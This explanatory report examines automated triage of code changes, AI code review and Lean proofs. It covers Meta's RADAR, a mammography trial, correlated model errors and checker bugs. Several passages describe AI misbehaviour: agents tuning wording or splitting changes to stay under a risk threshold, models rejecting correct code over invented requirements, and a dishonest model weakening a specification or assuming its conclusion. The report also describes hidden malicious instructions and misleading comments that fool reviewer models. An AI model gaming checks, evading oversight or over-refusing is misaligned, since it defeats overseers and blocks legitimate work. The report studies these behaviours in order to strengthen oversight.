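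Prime Video, a streaming service, has a similar problem. According to *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), about 5% of its code changes have historically caused incidents, and a risk model caught 78.8% of the incident-causing changes in a test. At those rates, 500 of every 10,000 changes would cause incidents, and the model would clear 106 of those 500 for release. This could still be better than Prime Video's practice of freezing all releases during live events, which also blocks the 95% of changes that cause no incidents.

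Triage can also work within a single change. Liu, Jabre and colleagues (2026), in *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes*, used Meta's risk model to highlight the two blocks of code that most influenced its score. The highlighted blocks made up 26% of the changed lines on average and included the lines behind past outages 54% of the time, about twice the rate expected from reading a random quarter of the lines. But a reviewer who read only those blocks would miss the lines behind almost half the outages.

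### RADAR, step by step

Meta now uses the score to decide which changes people need not review at all. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, RADAR, as a response to growing volume. The number of changes per developer had risen by about half in a year, and each change contained roughly twice as much code. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

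A change goes through these steps:

1. RADAR sorts changes by author and source. It separates people's changes from those of bots, and divides the bots' changes into rewrites that follow fixed rules, rewrites by a language model, and changes from RACER, a Meta coding agent that works from stored instructions called runbooks.
2. Eligibility rules exclude open-source code, code subject to US financial-reporting law and anything that needs additional reviews. A runbook must have caused no incidents in the past 60 days, and it has a daily limit of between 10 and 2,000 changes. A human author must have a suitable role and belong to a team with an on-call rota.
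3. The Diff Risk Score ranks the change against others. By default, only the safest 5% of people's changes and the safest 20% of bots' changes continue. For runbooks with a good record, the safest half do.
4. A language model reads the code. It approves a change only if every edit belongs to a safe category, such as formatting or removing unused code, and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. The next section discusses how accurate model reviewers are.
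5. Automatic checks confirm that the change meets the remaining conditions, including acceptable results from the build and tests.
6. A bot's change lands after a delay during which a person can still reject it. A human author can land a change immediately and have a colleague review it later, or, if it meets stricter criteria, without any human review.

Rewrites that follow fixed rules skip the risk score and the model review, because engineers approve the rewriting program once instead of checking each result. This saves reading, since one program may produce thousands of changes. Approving a language model once doesn't work, because its changes can differ each time.

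By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes, at a rate of up to 25,000 a day, and landed 331,720 of them. Each organisation within Meta can set its own thresholds. One organisation relies so heavily on the model reviewer that the risk score has almost no effect on its bots' changes.

Requiring a runbook to have a clean record may give less protection than it seems to. According to Liu and colleagues, about two in a thousand changes at Meta cause outages. By the rule of three, a runbook needs about 1,500 changes without an incident before anyone can be confident that it is even slightly safer than average. RADAR requires a minimum number of landed changes, but Adams and colleagues do not give the number.

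### What RADAR's safety record can prove

Engineers reverted RADAR-reviewed changes at one third the rate of other changes, and RADAR-reviewed changes caused production incidents at one fiftieth the rate. Adams and colleagues conclude that this kind of automation can reduce reviewers' workload without compromising safety. But RADAR selects the changes that look safest, which would probably have caused fewer incidents no matter who reviewed them.

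The earlier Meta data indicate the size of this effect. In 2023, the half of changes that the best model scored as safest caused 11.5% of incidents, about one eighth as many as the riskiest half, which caused 88.5%. Meta's normal process at the time included review by colleagues for both halves, so removing human reviewers cannot explain the gap. RADAR adds further filters to the score, such as a list of safe categories and the exclusion of sensitive code. Selection could plausibly account for the whole fiftyfold difference.

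The rates also don't isolate the changes that skipped human review, because they cover all the changes that RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 that it did not land itself. Some of those may have gone to a human reviewer, and any that never landed could not have caused an incident.

A footnote in the paper may be better evidence than either ratio, because it addresses whether human review would have caught the incidents. It reports that experts examined them and apparently judged that a human reviewer would have caught none, though the wording is not entirely clear. But these were the company's own experts, judging with hindsight what a colleague would have missed, and the paper does not report how many incidents they examined. If other changes cause incidents at a rate of two in a thousand, one fiftieth of that rate would mean only about 21 incidents in 535,290 changes.

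The gap for reverts is much smaller than the gap for incidents. One explanation is that the risk score was trained to predict incidents, so it is less effective at filtering out ordinary mistakes. Another is that engineers sometimes revert a change as a precaution. Reverts may also understate the faults in unread code, because people are less likely to find a mistake in code they have never looked at.

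Meta's change of threshold could have helped separate the effect of selection from that of human review. The company relaxed the limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Afterwards, RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes, and incidents and reverts remained low. However, Adams and colleagues don't give the approval rate before the switch, or separate safety figures for the two periods. They report only the overall ratios of one third and one fiftieth, which could hide a deterioration. If 50,000 of the 535,000 changes came after the switch and caused incidents at four times the earlier rate, the overall incident ratio of one fiftieth would be an average of about 1/64 before and 1/16 after.

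A more useful comparison would include only changes that scored between the 25th and 50th percentiles. If people reviewed most of these changes before the switch and few after it, a rise in the incident rate for this group would suggest that human review had been preventing some incidents. The comparison would still be imperfect, because other parts of RADAR also changed during the rollout.

Meta could avoid that problem by sending a random half of the qualifying changes to human reviewers anyway. If one in 25,000 unreviewed changes causes an incident and human review would halve that rate, the company would need roughly a million changes in each group to detect the difference reliably. People would have to read a million changes, almost all of them harmless. A trial that counted reverts instead of incidents could be much smaller, because reverts are presumably far more common.

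The paper's efficiency results are also less precise than they look. It reports that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%", but no duration can fall by more than 100%. The figure may mean that human-reviewed changes took more than three or four times as long. Time spent waiting for and undergoing review was 35% lower, but easy changes probably got through review faster than difficult ones even before RADAR existed.

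### Randomised evidence from breast cancer screening

Medical researchers have tested risk triage in a randomised trial, whereas the Meta evidence is not randomised. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, The Lancet, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this standard reading or reading with AI support. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*). The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

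Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard group, and 98.5% of healthy women in both groups got the all-clear. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next one, are the closest medical equivalent of escaped faults. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The confidence interval is wide even with 106,000 participants because interval cancers are rare.

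In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) reports that AI support also reduced the radiologists' reading by 44%. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how often screening led to treatment for harmless tumours.

This is much stronger evidence than RADAR's because the trial assigned women to groups at random. But at least one radiologist read every image, so the trial cannot show whether it is safe to leave some unread. A trial in Córdoba, Spain, led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot, tested this by applying two strategies to the same 31,301 women's examinations (*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, 2026). In the standard strategy, two radiologists read everything without AI. In the AI strategy, the software declared low-risk examinations normal, and two radiologists read the rest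 with its help.

The AI strategy left 19,917 examinations unread and reduced readings by 63.6%. It found 228 cancers, compared with 198, according to OncoDaily's summary. It also recalled more women for further tests (5.5% compared with 4.8%), a larger increase than the researchers had set as acceptable.

The radiologists in the standard strategy read every examination, including those the AI strategy left unread. They found 11 cancers among the examinations that the software had classified as normal, or 0.55 per 1,000. The two strategies together found 241 cancers among the other 11,384 examinations, or 21 per 1,000. The second rate is 38 times the first, even though people read both groups. Sorting alone can therefore produce a gap almost as large as the one Meta reports for incidents. Human reading still prevented some harm in the low-risk group.

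However, radiologists made about 3,600 readings of low-risk examinations for each of the 11 cancers, compared with about 316 per cancer for the standard strategy as a whole. Where radiologists are scarce, spending that time on higher-risk images could easily save more lives. The AI strategy found more cancers overall because the extra cancers it helped radiologists find in the images they did read outnumbered the 11 it missed. To make the same argument, a company that stops reviewing low-risk code would need to show a similar gain elsewhere, such as reviewers catching more faults in the risky changes.

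A threshold also needs to be retested whenever the screening software changes. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, the newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with the older version's 87.1%. A score of 9 therefore did not mean the same thing in both versions. Each version gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers, so the update did little to find the cancers that screening had missed.

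### Graded oversight in regulated fields

Meta's score estimates how likely a change is to cause an incident. A bank regulator may care more about how bad the consequences would be. The Bank of Thailand's 2025 policy, for example, requires human participation or oversight when AI is used to approve loans, open accounts or authorise transfers. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) proposes extending this principle to the code behind such decisions. Each coding task would get a level of oversight based on whether it affects a regulated function, how close it is to customers, whether the bank can undo it and how sensitive the data are.

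| Level of oversight | What a person does | Example at a bank |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | Approves the plan before the agent writes code, and later the release | Changing the threshold for approving loans |
| Middle | Approves the release | Updating the transfer screen in the mobile app |
| Lowest | Steps in if monitoring finds a problem | Adding a field to an internal log |

Sorting changes by their consequences makes sense for rare and severe harms, because nobody has to predict which change will go wrong. It also directs reviewers to changes whose faults sampling would probably miss. Kang estimates that a bank would keep 84–97% of the speed of unsupervised agents. But this estimate assumes that 60–80% of tasks qualify for the lowest level, and Kang has no data from real use.

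A type of task can move to a lower level after 20 consecutive clean releases, provided that people reject fewer than 5% of its changes and the compliance department agrees. With only 20 releases, the exact version of the rule of three gives an upper limit of 14% on the failure rate, so a type of task that fails one time in ten could still pass.

Kang also claims that increasing any of the four risks never lowers the level of oversight, but under the published rules it can. The rules assign customer-facing tasks to the middle level before checking whether the code connects directly to a regulated function, so a customer-facing tool with such a connection gets only the middle level, while an internal tool with the same connection gets the highest. Reordering the checks would fix this mistake, which is awkward in a scheme meant to decide what people can safely leave unread.

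### Staying under the threshold

When a score determines who has to wait for a reviewer, authors have a reason to lower it, and Meta gives them advice on how to do so. The review screen shown by Liu and colleagues warns one author that a two-character test plan is too short, and recommends smaller changes and a second reviewer. Following this advice may make the code safer, but an author could also write a longer test plan without testing anything more, or split a risky change into five parts that each look harmless. The version of the score that uses a language model is based on the title and test plan as well as the code, so better wording alone might lower it.

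Coding agents could make this worse without anyone intending it. If a company rewards an agent, or the team that writes its instructions, for changes that land quickly, the agent or team will tend to keep whatever phrasing and change size scores low enough to pass. Kang lists evasion of the classification as a threat and suggests tracing which other systems a change affects, but concedes that wrong information entered with confidence can still defeat the rules. Neither Adams and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues measure how often authors adjust their changes to get a lower score.

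If unusually many changes score just below the threshold, authors are probably aiming for it. Scoring related changes together would make it less useful to split a change into smaller ones. Reviewing a random sample of the changes below the threshold also helps, because authors cannot influence which ones the company picks. At 60 changes each working day, the company would review about 15,000 a year. If all were clean, that would rule out a fault rate above 1 in 5,000, assuming the reviewers missed nothing. The sample is too small to detect incidents as rare as RADAR's, but the company would notice fairly quickly if changes with ordinary mistakes had started scoring below the threshold.

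## Using models to review models

At Meta, a language model reads many of the changes that RADAR lands without a human reviewer. If models can review what people have no time to read, review can grow as fast as output, because a company whose agents write twice as much code can also run twice as many reviewing agents.

Using models to review models would solve the capacity problem only if the models found faults about as well as the people they replace, including the faults that other models produce. Where a person still decides, the model's comments would also have to save that person time. Somebody would also have to notice if the model reviewers began to fail, or the company would not know that it needed people again.

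### How many known bugs models catch

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether software teams could let AI both write and review code with little or no human supervision. Many earlier benchmarks compared a model's comments with those left by human reviewers, so a model lost marks for a valid point the humans had missed. Its new benchmark, CRBugBench, instead measures whether a review finds a bug that people confirmed and fixed.

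It has 1,000 tasks from public projects. Half use bugs that human reviewers caught before the change was merged, and half use bugs found afterwards. To trace the later ones, the researchers started from pull requests that fixed a reported bug and used the version history to find the pull request that had last touched the lines the fix altered or deleted. This method can identify the wrong change, such as one that only reorganised the code, so a model screened out doubtful cases. The researchers checked 40 of the identified bugs by hand and found that 37 were valid. They built another 800 tasks in the same way from two very large code collections at one company.

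In each task, an agent receives the proposed change and the project as it stood at the time, without any later history. Nobody tells it that there is a bug. It can search and run the code before listing its findings in order of severity. Three models then vote on whether any of the top five findings describes the known bug. Their verdicts agreed almost perfectly with the researchers' own on a sample of 40 reviews.

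The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9% of the bugs in the public tasks, at an average of $2.97 and ten minutes per review. Claude Opus 4.6, the model's predecessor from five months earlier, caught 47.7%. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught. It also found 64.2% of the bugs they had missed, which is strong evidence for model review. However, the known bug was at the top of the agent's list in only 36.2% of those cases, so a developer would often have had to read further to find it.

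Detection was up to 25.5% lower on the company's code than on the public projects, apparently meaning percentage points. Only 22.8% of the company's bugs were visible in the changed lines alone, compared with 46.1% in the public projects, but this accounts for just a fifth of the gap in detection. The models' training data may also have included some of the public code and its later fixes, but cannot have included the private code. A company with a large private codebase should therefore expect results closer to the lower figures.

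Agents missed more bugs in pull requests that were large, mixed several kinds of file, or were meant to fix another bug. They caught severe faults more often than minor ones, and functional errors more often than usability problems. They rarely missed a bug because they hadn't opened the right file. They opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs, but commented on it in only 80.2% and identified the bug in 56.2%. They spent only 8% of their steps running code. In a task from the browser-testing project Selenium, every model approved a faulty condition because it was described as working as intended in both a code comment and the pull request's description.

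### What a benchmark of known bugs leaves out

CRBugBench contains only bugs that somebody eventually found. Suppose a set of changes contains 100 known bugs and 50 that nobody has noticed. An agent that catches 72 of the known bugs might catch none of the others or all of them, so its overall detection rate could be from 48% to 81%. Bugs that nobody has noticed are probably harder to find, which suggests a rate toward the lower end. But models also find faults that people had overlooked for years, as curl's maintainers discovered.

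The comparison with human reviewers has a related problem. Yang and colleagues report that people alone catch 50% of the bugs and that people and the best agent together catch 82.1%. People score 50% because the researchers drew half the tasks from bugs that reviewers had caught. If 80% of the tasks had come from that group, people would have scored 80%. The researchers found roughly equal numbers of caught and missed bugs while building the benchmark, but those numbers depend on how hard each kind is to trace. The 82.1% is the average of 100% on the bugs reviewers caught and the agent's 64.2% on the bugs they missed. It does not come from an experiment in which people worked with an agent, and people might behave differently if they did.

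Every task contains a bug, so the benchmark also cannot measure how often an agent reports a bug in a correct change. Opus 5 listed about six findings per review. At most a few of them could have described the known bug, and the benchmark does not measure how many of the rest were real.

### Why a second model adds less than it seems to

If one model misses too many bugs, a company can add a second. Suppose each misses 28.1% of bugs, like the best agent on the public tasks. Then 7.9% of bugs (0.281 × 0.281) will get past both models if their misses are independent, but 28.1% will still get through if they miss exactly the same bugs.

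Correlated errors, mistakes that two reviewers share, put most real pairs somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the overlap. When both reviewers have the same miss rate m, the share that both miss is

m² + ρ × m(1 − m),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. The m² is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the rest is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses.

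The researchers measured ρ for pairs of models from a set of 15 open-weight models. The models judged simple claims such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two", and the researchers read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. With one method of reading them, ρ averaged 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. The table applies those values to the two reviewers above, though the correlation for bugs in code may differ.

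| Correlation between misses | Bugs that both reviewers miss |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 7.9% |
| 0.26 (different families) | 13.1% |
| 0.36 (same family) | 15.2% |
| 1 (identical) | 28.1% |

Choosing a reviewer from another family reduces the share of missed bugs by only about two percentage points here. Better reviewers would help more. If each missed 20% of bugs, two from the same family would together miss only 9.8%. Gorbett and colleagues similarly found that mixing families barely changed how often both models accepted the same false claim. The rate was 8.9% across families and 9.8% or 8.4% within them, depending on the method.

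Larger panels run into the same limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. A panel of k judges is equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent votes, where ρ is the average correlation between judges. With a correlation of 0.39, the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could exceed 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected from independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people on sentences that often divide opinion, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable minority readings.

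A panel of models can do better than its best member, though Kohli's did not. *SynthAVE* (2026) used models to check product data for online shops. It estimated that its 21 judges were worth about 2.6 votes, but the panel beat every individual judge.

On CRBugBench, combining model reviewers helped only slightly. One run of GPT-5.6 Sol caught 65.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had found. Three runs of it, merged by an agent, caught 68.0%, while three different models caught 66.8%. If the three runs had been independent and merging had lost nothing, they would have caught about 96%. Both combinations cost more than three times as much as one run. Asking the single model for a more comprehensive list raised its score to 71.3% at a slightly lower cost.

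### Whether reviewers miss what the author missed

These correlations compare reviewers with each other. For delegated review, it matters more whether the reviewing model overlooks the mistakes the writing model makes. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that it will, because models from one family share their training, and because a reviewer with no outside statement of what the code should do can only check the code against itself. In the earlier online shop example, an agent counted the 30 days for returns from the order date. Another copy of the model, reading the same instruction, might well make the same assumption and approve the change.

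Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested reviewers on 30 pieces of work that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, including code, tutorials and scripts for talks. Each contained five planted errors. In a fresh session, Claude found 56 of the 150 errors, and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both models found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85, or 56.7%.

Two reviews by Claude found 42.7%, so adding another model helped. But two independent reviewers with the same individual scores would have found about 96 errors. The pair found fewer, which implies a correlation of about 0.31 between the two models' misses, close to the values from the other studies. GPT-5.4 may also have helped mainly because it was a better reviewer than Claude. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as one by each model, and the difference was not statistically significant.

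The exact figures deserve little weight. All the material was in Korean, and a program decided whether each finding matched an error, sometimes crediting a comment only for pointing to the right line. Claude's 56 was also the best of its three runs, and the other two found 37 and 29.

Neither this experiment nor CRBugBench directly tests the argument about shared blind spots. The errors in Song's experiment were planted, so they are not mistakes that Claude made without noticing. Many of the bugs in CRBugBench date from before coding agents existed, so people wrote them. A model that catches 71.9% of the benchmark's bugs could catch a smaller share of its own.

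### Whether models favour their own work

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) had ten models judge code that they had written themselves. It compared the ratings models gave in the conversation where they had just produced the work with the ratings they gave the same work in a new conversation.

Models were more lenient when they reviewed their work in the conversation where they had written it than in a new one, especially if the code was bad. The researchers measured how often models rated a patch that passed its tests higher than one that failed. This happened 99% of the time in a new conversation, but only 89% of the time when the model wrote and rated the patch in a single response. In one test with code that followed malicious instructions hidden in a project, models were five times as likely to approve the patch in the original conversation as in a new one.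 Just telling a model that it had written something made little difference.

This is encouraging for delegated review, because starting a new conversation is easy. The 99% figure also suggests that a model can recognise many of its own failures in a fresh context. It probably overstates how well models do with subtle bugs, since agents missed many of the bugs in CRBugBench. Companies should test a reviewing model on its own output in the setting where they will use it, because tests on other people's code would not reveal its leniency towards its own work.

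A different kind of favouritism can arise when a model chooses between two pieces of work. *Style, Not Self* (2026) found that Claude Haiku preferred its own program to DeepSeek's 75.2% of the time, but Gemini and DeepSeek, judging the same pairs, also preferred Claude's about 64% of the time. Much of the preference was for documented code, and no significant self-preference remained once the researchers gave all the programs the same style. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) likewise found that models share a preference for model-written text, with no detectable extra preference for their own.

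A shared preference for model-written text could still lead models to choose a model's work over a person's when the person's is better. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees. Using a reviewer from another company would not remove a bias that most models share.

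### Correct code that models reject

A high detection rate is of little use if the reviewer also rejects many correct changes. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models correct and faulty solutions to more than 700 small programming problems and asked them to decide, without running the code, whether each program met its written requirement.

On one set of problems, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct programs when it only had to answer yes or no. When it also had to explain its answer and fix any fault, it rejected 73.2%. Its acceptance of faulty programs fell from 2.4% to zero, so the longer instructions made it stricter rather than more accurate. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rejection of correct programs rose less, from 26.2% to 36.0%. In nearly half of the false rejections that came with reasons, the reason given was faulty logic, often without an input that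 would show the fault. In another 14.1%, the reason was that the program broke a requirement that did not exist.

These models are old, and current agents can run the code they review, so their false alarm rates may be much lower. But even a low rate causes trouble when faults are rare. If 10 of 1,000 changes are faulty, a reviewer that catches 71.9% of faulty changes will find about seven of them.

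| Correct changes rejected | Faulty changes caught | False alarms | Share of rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26.2% | 7 | 259 | 3% |
| 2% | 7 | 20 | 27% |

Anyone who has to check these rejections may soon start dismissing them, including the seven that matter. Jin and Chen suggest running the original program and the model's "fixed" version through the same tests, so that a plausible explanation alone isn't enough for a rejection. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 11% of developers said they had scaled back AI review when it was imprecise or badly presented, and 26% had told the AI to change its tone or write less.

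### Whether model comments save people time

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people review code faster when a model has reviewed it first. Twenty-nine professional developers carried out 72 reviews of small programs with planted problems, such as code that used base 8 when it should have converted numbers to base 16. The researchers asked each developer to review three programs: one without help, one starting from a review by GPT-4, and one starting from a complete list of the planted problems. The researchers had written that list themselves but presented it as a model's work.

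| | No model review | GPT-4's review | Complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems usually found | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Average number of problems reported | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |

Developers reported more problems when they started from GPT-4's review, but the additional ones were mostly minor. They found no more of the serious, planted problems than they did without help. GPT-4's review identified 42% of the planted problems on average, and developers who had read it added few others. They kept 89% of its comments and concentrated on the lines it mentioned. They commented on 371 different lines across all the reviews that started from GPT-4's, compared with 484 in the reviews they did without help.

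The model's review didn't save time either. The differences in time were not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that it slowed people down. The complete list is the more relevant comparison because today's models would probably catch far more than 42% of the planted problems. With that list, developers found twice as many of the planted problems, and the time they took was not significantly different. This helps a company that wants fewer faults to get past review, but it doesn't shorten the queue.

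Developers could not know that the list was complete, so they still had to read the code and check each comment. Even a perfect reviewer therefore saves little time until people trust it enough to stop checking. Most developers in Newman and colleagues' survey did say AI made their reviews faster, but some may have been checking less. In the same survey, 46% worried that relying too much on AI would make reviews shallower. Respondents suggested useful remedies for wordy and inaccurate comments, but none for overreliance.

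Tufano and colleagues recommend showing people the model's review only after they have finished their own. This keeps the two opinions separate and could catch faults that either would miss alone. But it requires a person to read everything first, which companies with long queues are trying to avoid.

### Noticing when the reviewers fail

When two models approve a change, a reviewer can't tell from the approvals whether both are right or both made the same mistake. Gorbett and colleagues exposed some shared errors without knowing the right answers by asking models to judge a claim and its opposite separately, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so when two models accept both, they share an error. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject its opposite. After correcting for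 the models' tendency to answer yes, the researchers found that the check exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that pairs of models had both accepted in their written answers.

A company can also plant faults, or have people read a random sample of what the models approved. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives a reason to keep running such tests. The organisation built an automated judge to decide whether a client would accept an AI's freelance work and calibrated it on earlier models, but concluded that human judges were still necessary. In one job, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and malformed. A judge calibrated on older models might miss this kind of fault.

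Yang and colleagues advise companies to build a version of CRBugBench from their own history. The advice is sensible, but half of the benchmark's public tasks came from comments by human reviewers. A company that stops human review will stop adding bugs from that source. Its newer tests would include only faults that caused enough trouble for someone to report them, and the models' score could rise because nobody was finding the bugs they missed.

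### What is left for people

The case for fully automating review is stronger than it was at the start of 2026. Models catch most of the known bugs that got past human reviewers, and the best score rose by 24 percentage points in five months. Compared with agents, people did relatively worse on severe bugs and reliability problems. False alarms also matter less if another agent handles them, because they then take computing time instead of a person's attention. If people who read a model's review mostly check what it flags, their approval may add little safety for the hour it takes.

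However, the best results come from public projects, and detection was much lower on the one company's code that the researchers tested. A false comment in the code can mislead every model at once, which an attacker could exploit. Human reviewers were also relatively better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, which may not cause an incident for years. Automation could even erode the ability to return to human review. One developer quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* asked, "How can you review what you do not yet know how to build?"

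Yang and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports leaving people out of review only for narrow changes where a mistake would do little harm. That seems right for the models they tested, although newer ones may already do better. There is a good case for having a model read nearly every change first, since this costs a few dollars and catches faults that would otherwise be missed. People could then focus on large or mixed changes and on code where mistakes would do serious harm, while reading enough of the rest to measure what the models miss.

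People also know things that are not in the code. The shop's agent made its mistake because nobody had told it when the 30 days start. A reviewing model could easily catch that mistake, but only if somebody had written the policy where the model could read it.

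## Formal specification and machine-checked proof

A formal specification defines what a program must do, but not how, in a language with an exact meaning. Once somebody has written down the shop's returns policy, they can restate it formally as "a customer may return an order if and only if today is at most 30 days after the delivery date."

Some researchers propose that people read only the specification. A model would write the program and a mathematical proof that the program meets the specification. A small program called a proof checker would then accept the proof only if every step follows. People would read a few lines instead of thousands, so the speed at which models write code would matter much less.

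### A sorting function and its proof

Take a function that sorts a list of numbers. The result must be in ascending order, and it must contain the same numbers as the original list, each as often as before. In Lean, a language for writing programs, specifications and proofs, this takes two lines:

```lean
def Sorts (f : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs : List Nat, (f xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ ∀ n, (f xs).count n = xs.count n
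```

`Sorts f` means that the function `f` sorts correctly. For every list `xs`, each number in the result is no larger than any number after it, and every number `n` occurs in the result exactly as often as in `xs`.

A model might supply this program:

```lean
def place (n : Nat) : List Nat → List Nat
  | [] => [n]
  | x :: xs => if n ≤ x then n :: x :: xs else x :: place n xs

def sort : List Nat → List Nat
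  | [] => []
  | x :: xs => place x (sort xs)
```

The function `place` puts a number into a list that is already in order, just before the first number that is at least as large. The function `sort` starts with an empty list and places the numbers one at a time.

To prove `Sorts sort`, the model has to establish two facts about `place`:

- Placing `n` in a list adds one `n` and changes no other count.
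- If the list was in ascending order before, it still is afterwards.

The proof of the second fact has three cases. If the list is empty, the result contains only `n`. If `n` is no larger than the first number `x`, `n` goes in front, and since every number after `x` is at least as large as `x`, it is also at least as large as `n`. Otherwise `x` stays in front of `n` and the remaining numbers, none of which is smaller than `x`.

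The rest follows by induction. The proof shows that `sort` works on the empty list, and that if it works on a list, it also works on that list with one more number added. The checker confirms these steps without running the program, and the result holds for lists of every length.

Suppose the model adds a rule that `place` leaves the list unchanged when `n` is already there. The list 3, 1, 3 then becomes 1, 3. The model can still prove that the result is in ascending order. But it can't prove that the counts match, because 3 occurs twice in the original and only once in the result, so the checker rejects any attempt.

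When the checker rejects a proof, the program may still be correct, because the model may have failed to find a proof that exists. The model can show that the program is wrong by proving that it does not meet the specification. For the faulty program, the list 3, 1, 3 is enough as a counterexample.

The checker's verdict does not depend on who wrote the program or how, so nobody needs to trust the model or read its work. A careless or dishonest model could only succeed by changing what it has to prove. It could weaken the specification, leave a gap of the kind Lean allows in unfinished work, or add the conclusion as an assumption. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyProver, a system for writing Lean proofs. It blocks all three by freezing the specification before the model starts, rejecting proofs with gaps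 and allowing only approved assumptions.

### How proof differs from tests and type checking

*The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on how precisely developers can state what they want, happens to show how tests can miss a sorting program's dropped duplicates. Its two example tests sort the lists 1, 3, 2 and 1, 0, −5, neither of which repeats a number. A third test generates thousands of random lists but only checks that each result is sorted. The faulty program passes all three tests, and a program that always returned an empty list would pass the third.

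Better tests would catch this fault, but random tests, like random samples of output, can miss rare faults. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, calculate that a program that fails on one input in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 random tests. They cite a search routine in Java's standard library that miscalculated the midpoint of very long lists for nearly a decade because nobody had tested it on a list that long.

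Tests have an advantage over proofs because they run the actual program on a machine. A proof covers every input, but only for the parts of the system that the specification describes.

Type checking gives a weaker guarantee, and most programmers already use it. A type checker can confirm that `sort` takes a list of numbers and returns a list of numbers, but the faulty version also passes this check. Some languages allow more detailed types, such as one that lets a program multiply two matrices only if their dimensions are compatible. In Lean, a whole specification can be a type, and checking a proof is a form of type checking.

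Other verification languages, such as Dafny, search for much of the proof automatically. *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark of verified programming, notes that this search can fail on complex properties and that the model then has to supply intermediate steps. Supplying them requires much the same reasoning as writing a proof in Lean.

### What people still have to trust

The proof about `sort` concerns a mathematical function. A compiler has to translate that function into machine instructions, and a processor has to carry them out. A fault in either could produce an unsorted list even if the proof is correct. People therefore have to trust the compiler, the hardware, the proof checker, any stated assumptions and the specification.

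They can prove some of these parts correct too. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the assembly code it generates behaves as the original program allows. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the limits of this guarantee in detail. The guarantee does not cover the code that first reads the C program or the tools that turn the assembly into a finished file, and it relies on people having correctly defined what C programs and x86-64 assembly do. The part of CompCert that decides where the processor keeps intermediate values has no proof, but a verified program checks its output every time. Researchers now propose the same division of labour for language models.

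The checker matters most, because a bug in it could let through a false proof of anything. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about numbers. Lean accepted it because of such a bug, and so did nanoda, a separately written checker. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) attributes this to unrelated bugs in the two checkers. Developers had already fixed the one in nanoda, but the false proof passed a version from a week earlier. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of the report.

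This slightly weakens the argument for using several checkers. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a critical blog post, objected that there was no known case of an independent checker catching an error that the main one had let through. Two days later, de Moura reported several. An AI specialised in security had helped find more mistakes in Lean's checker, and nanoda caught all of them. Checkers can share mistakes, as model reviewers do. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean because its developers had carried over that part of the design. But it is much easier to write checkers independently, in different languages, than to find two models with unrelated blind spots.

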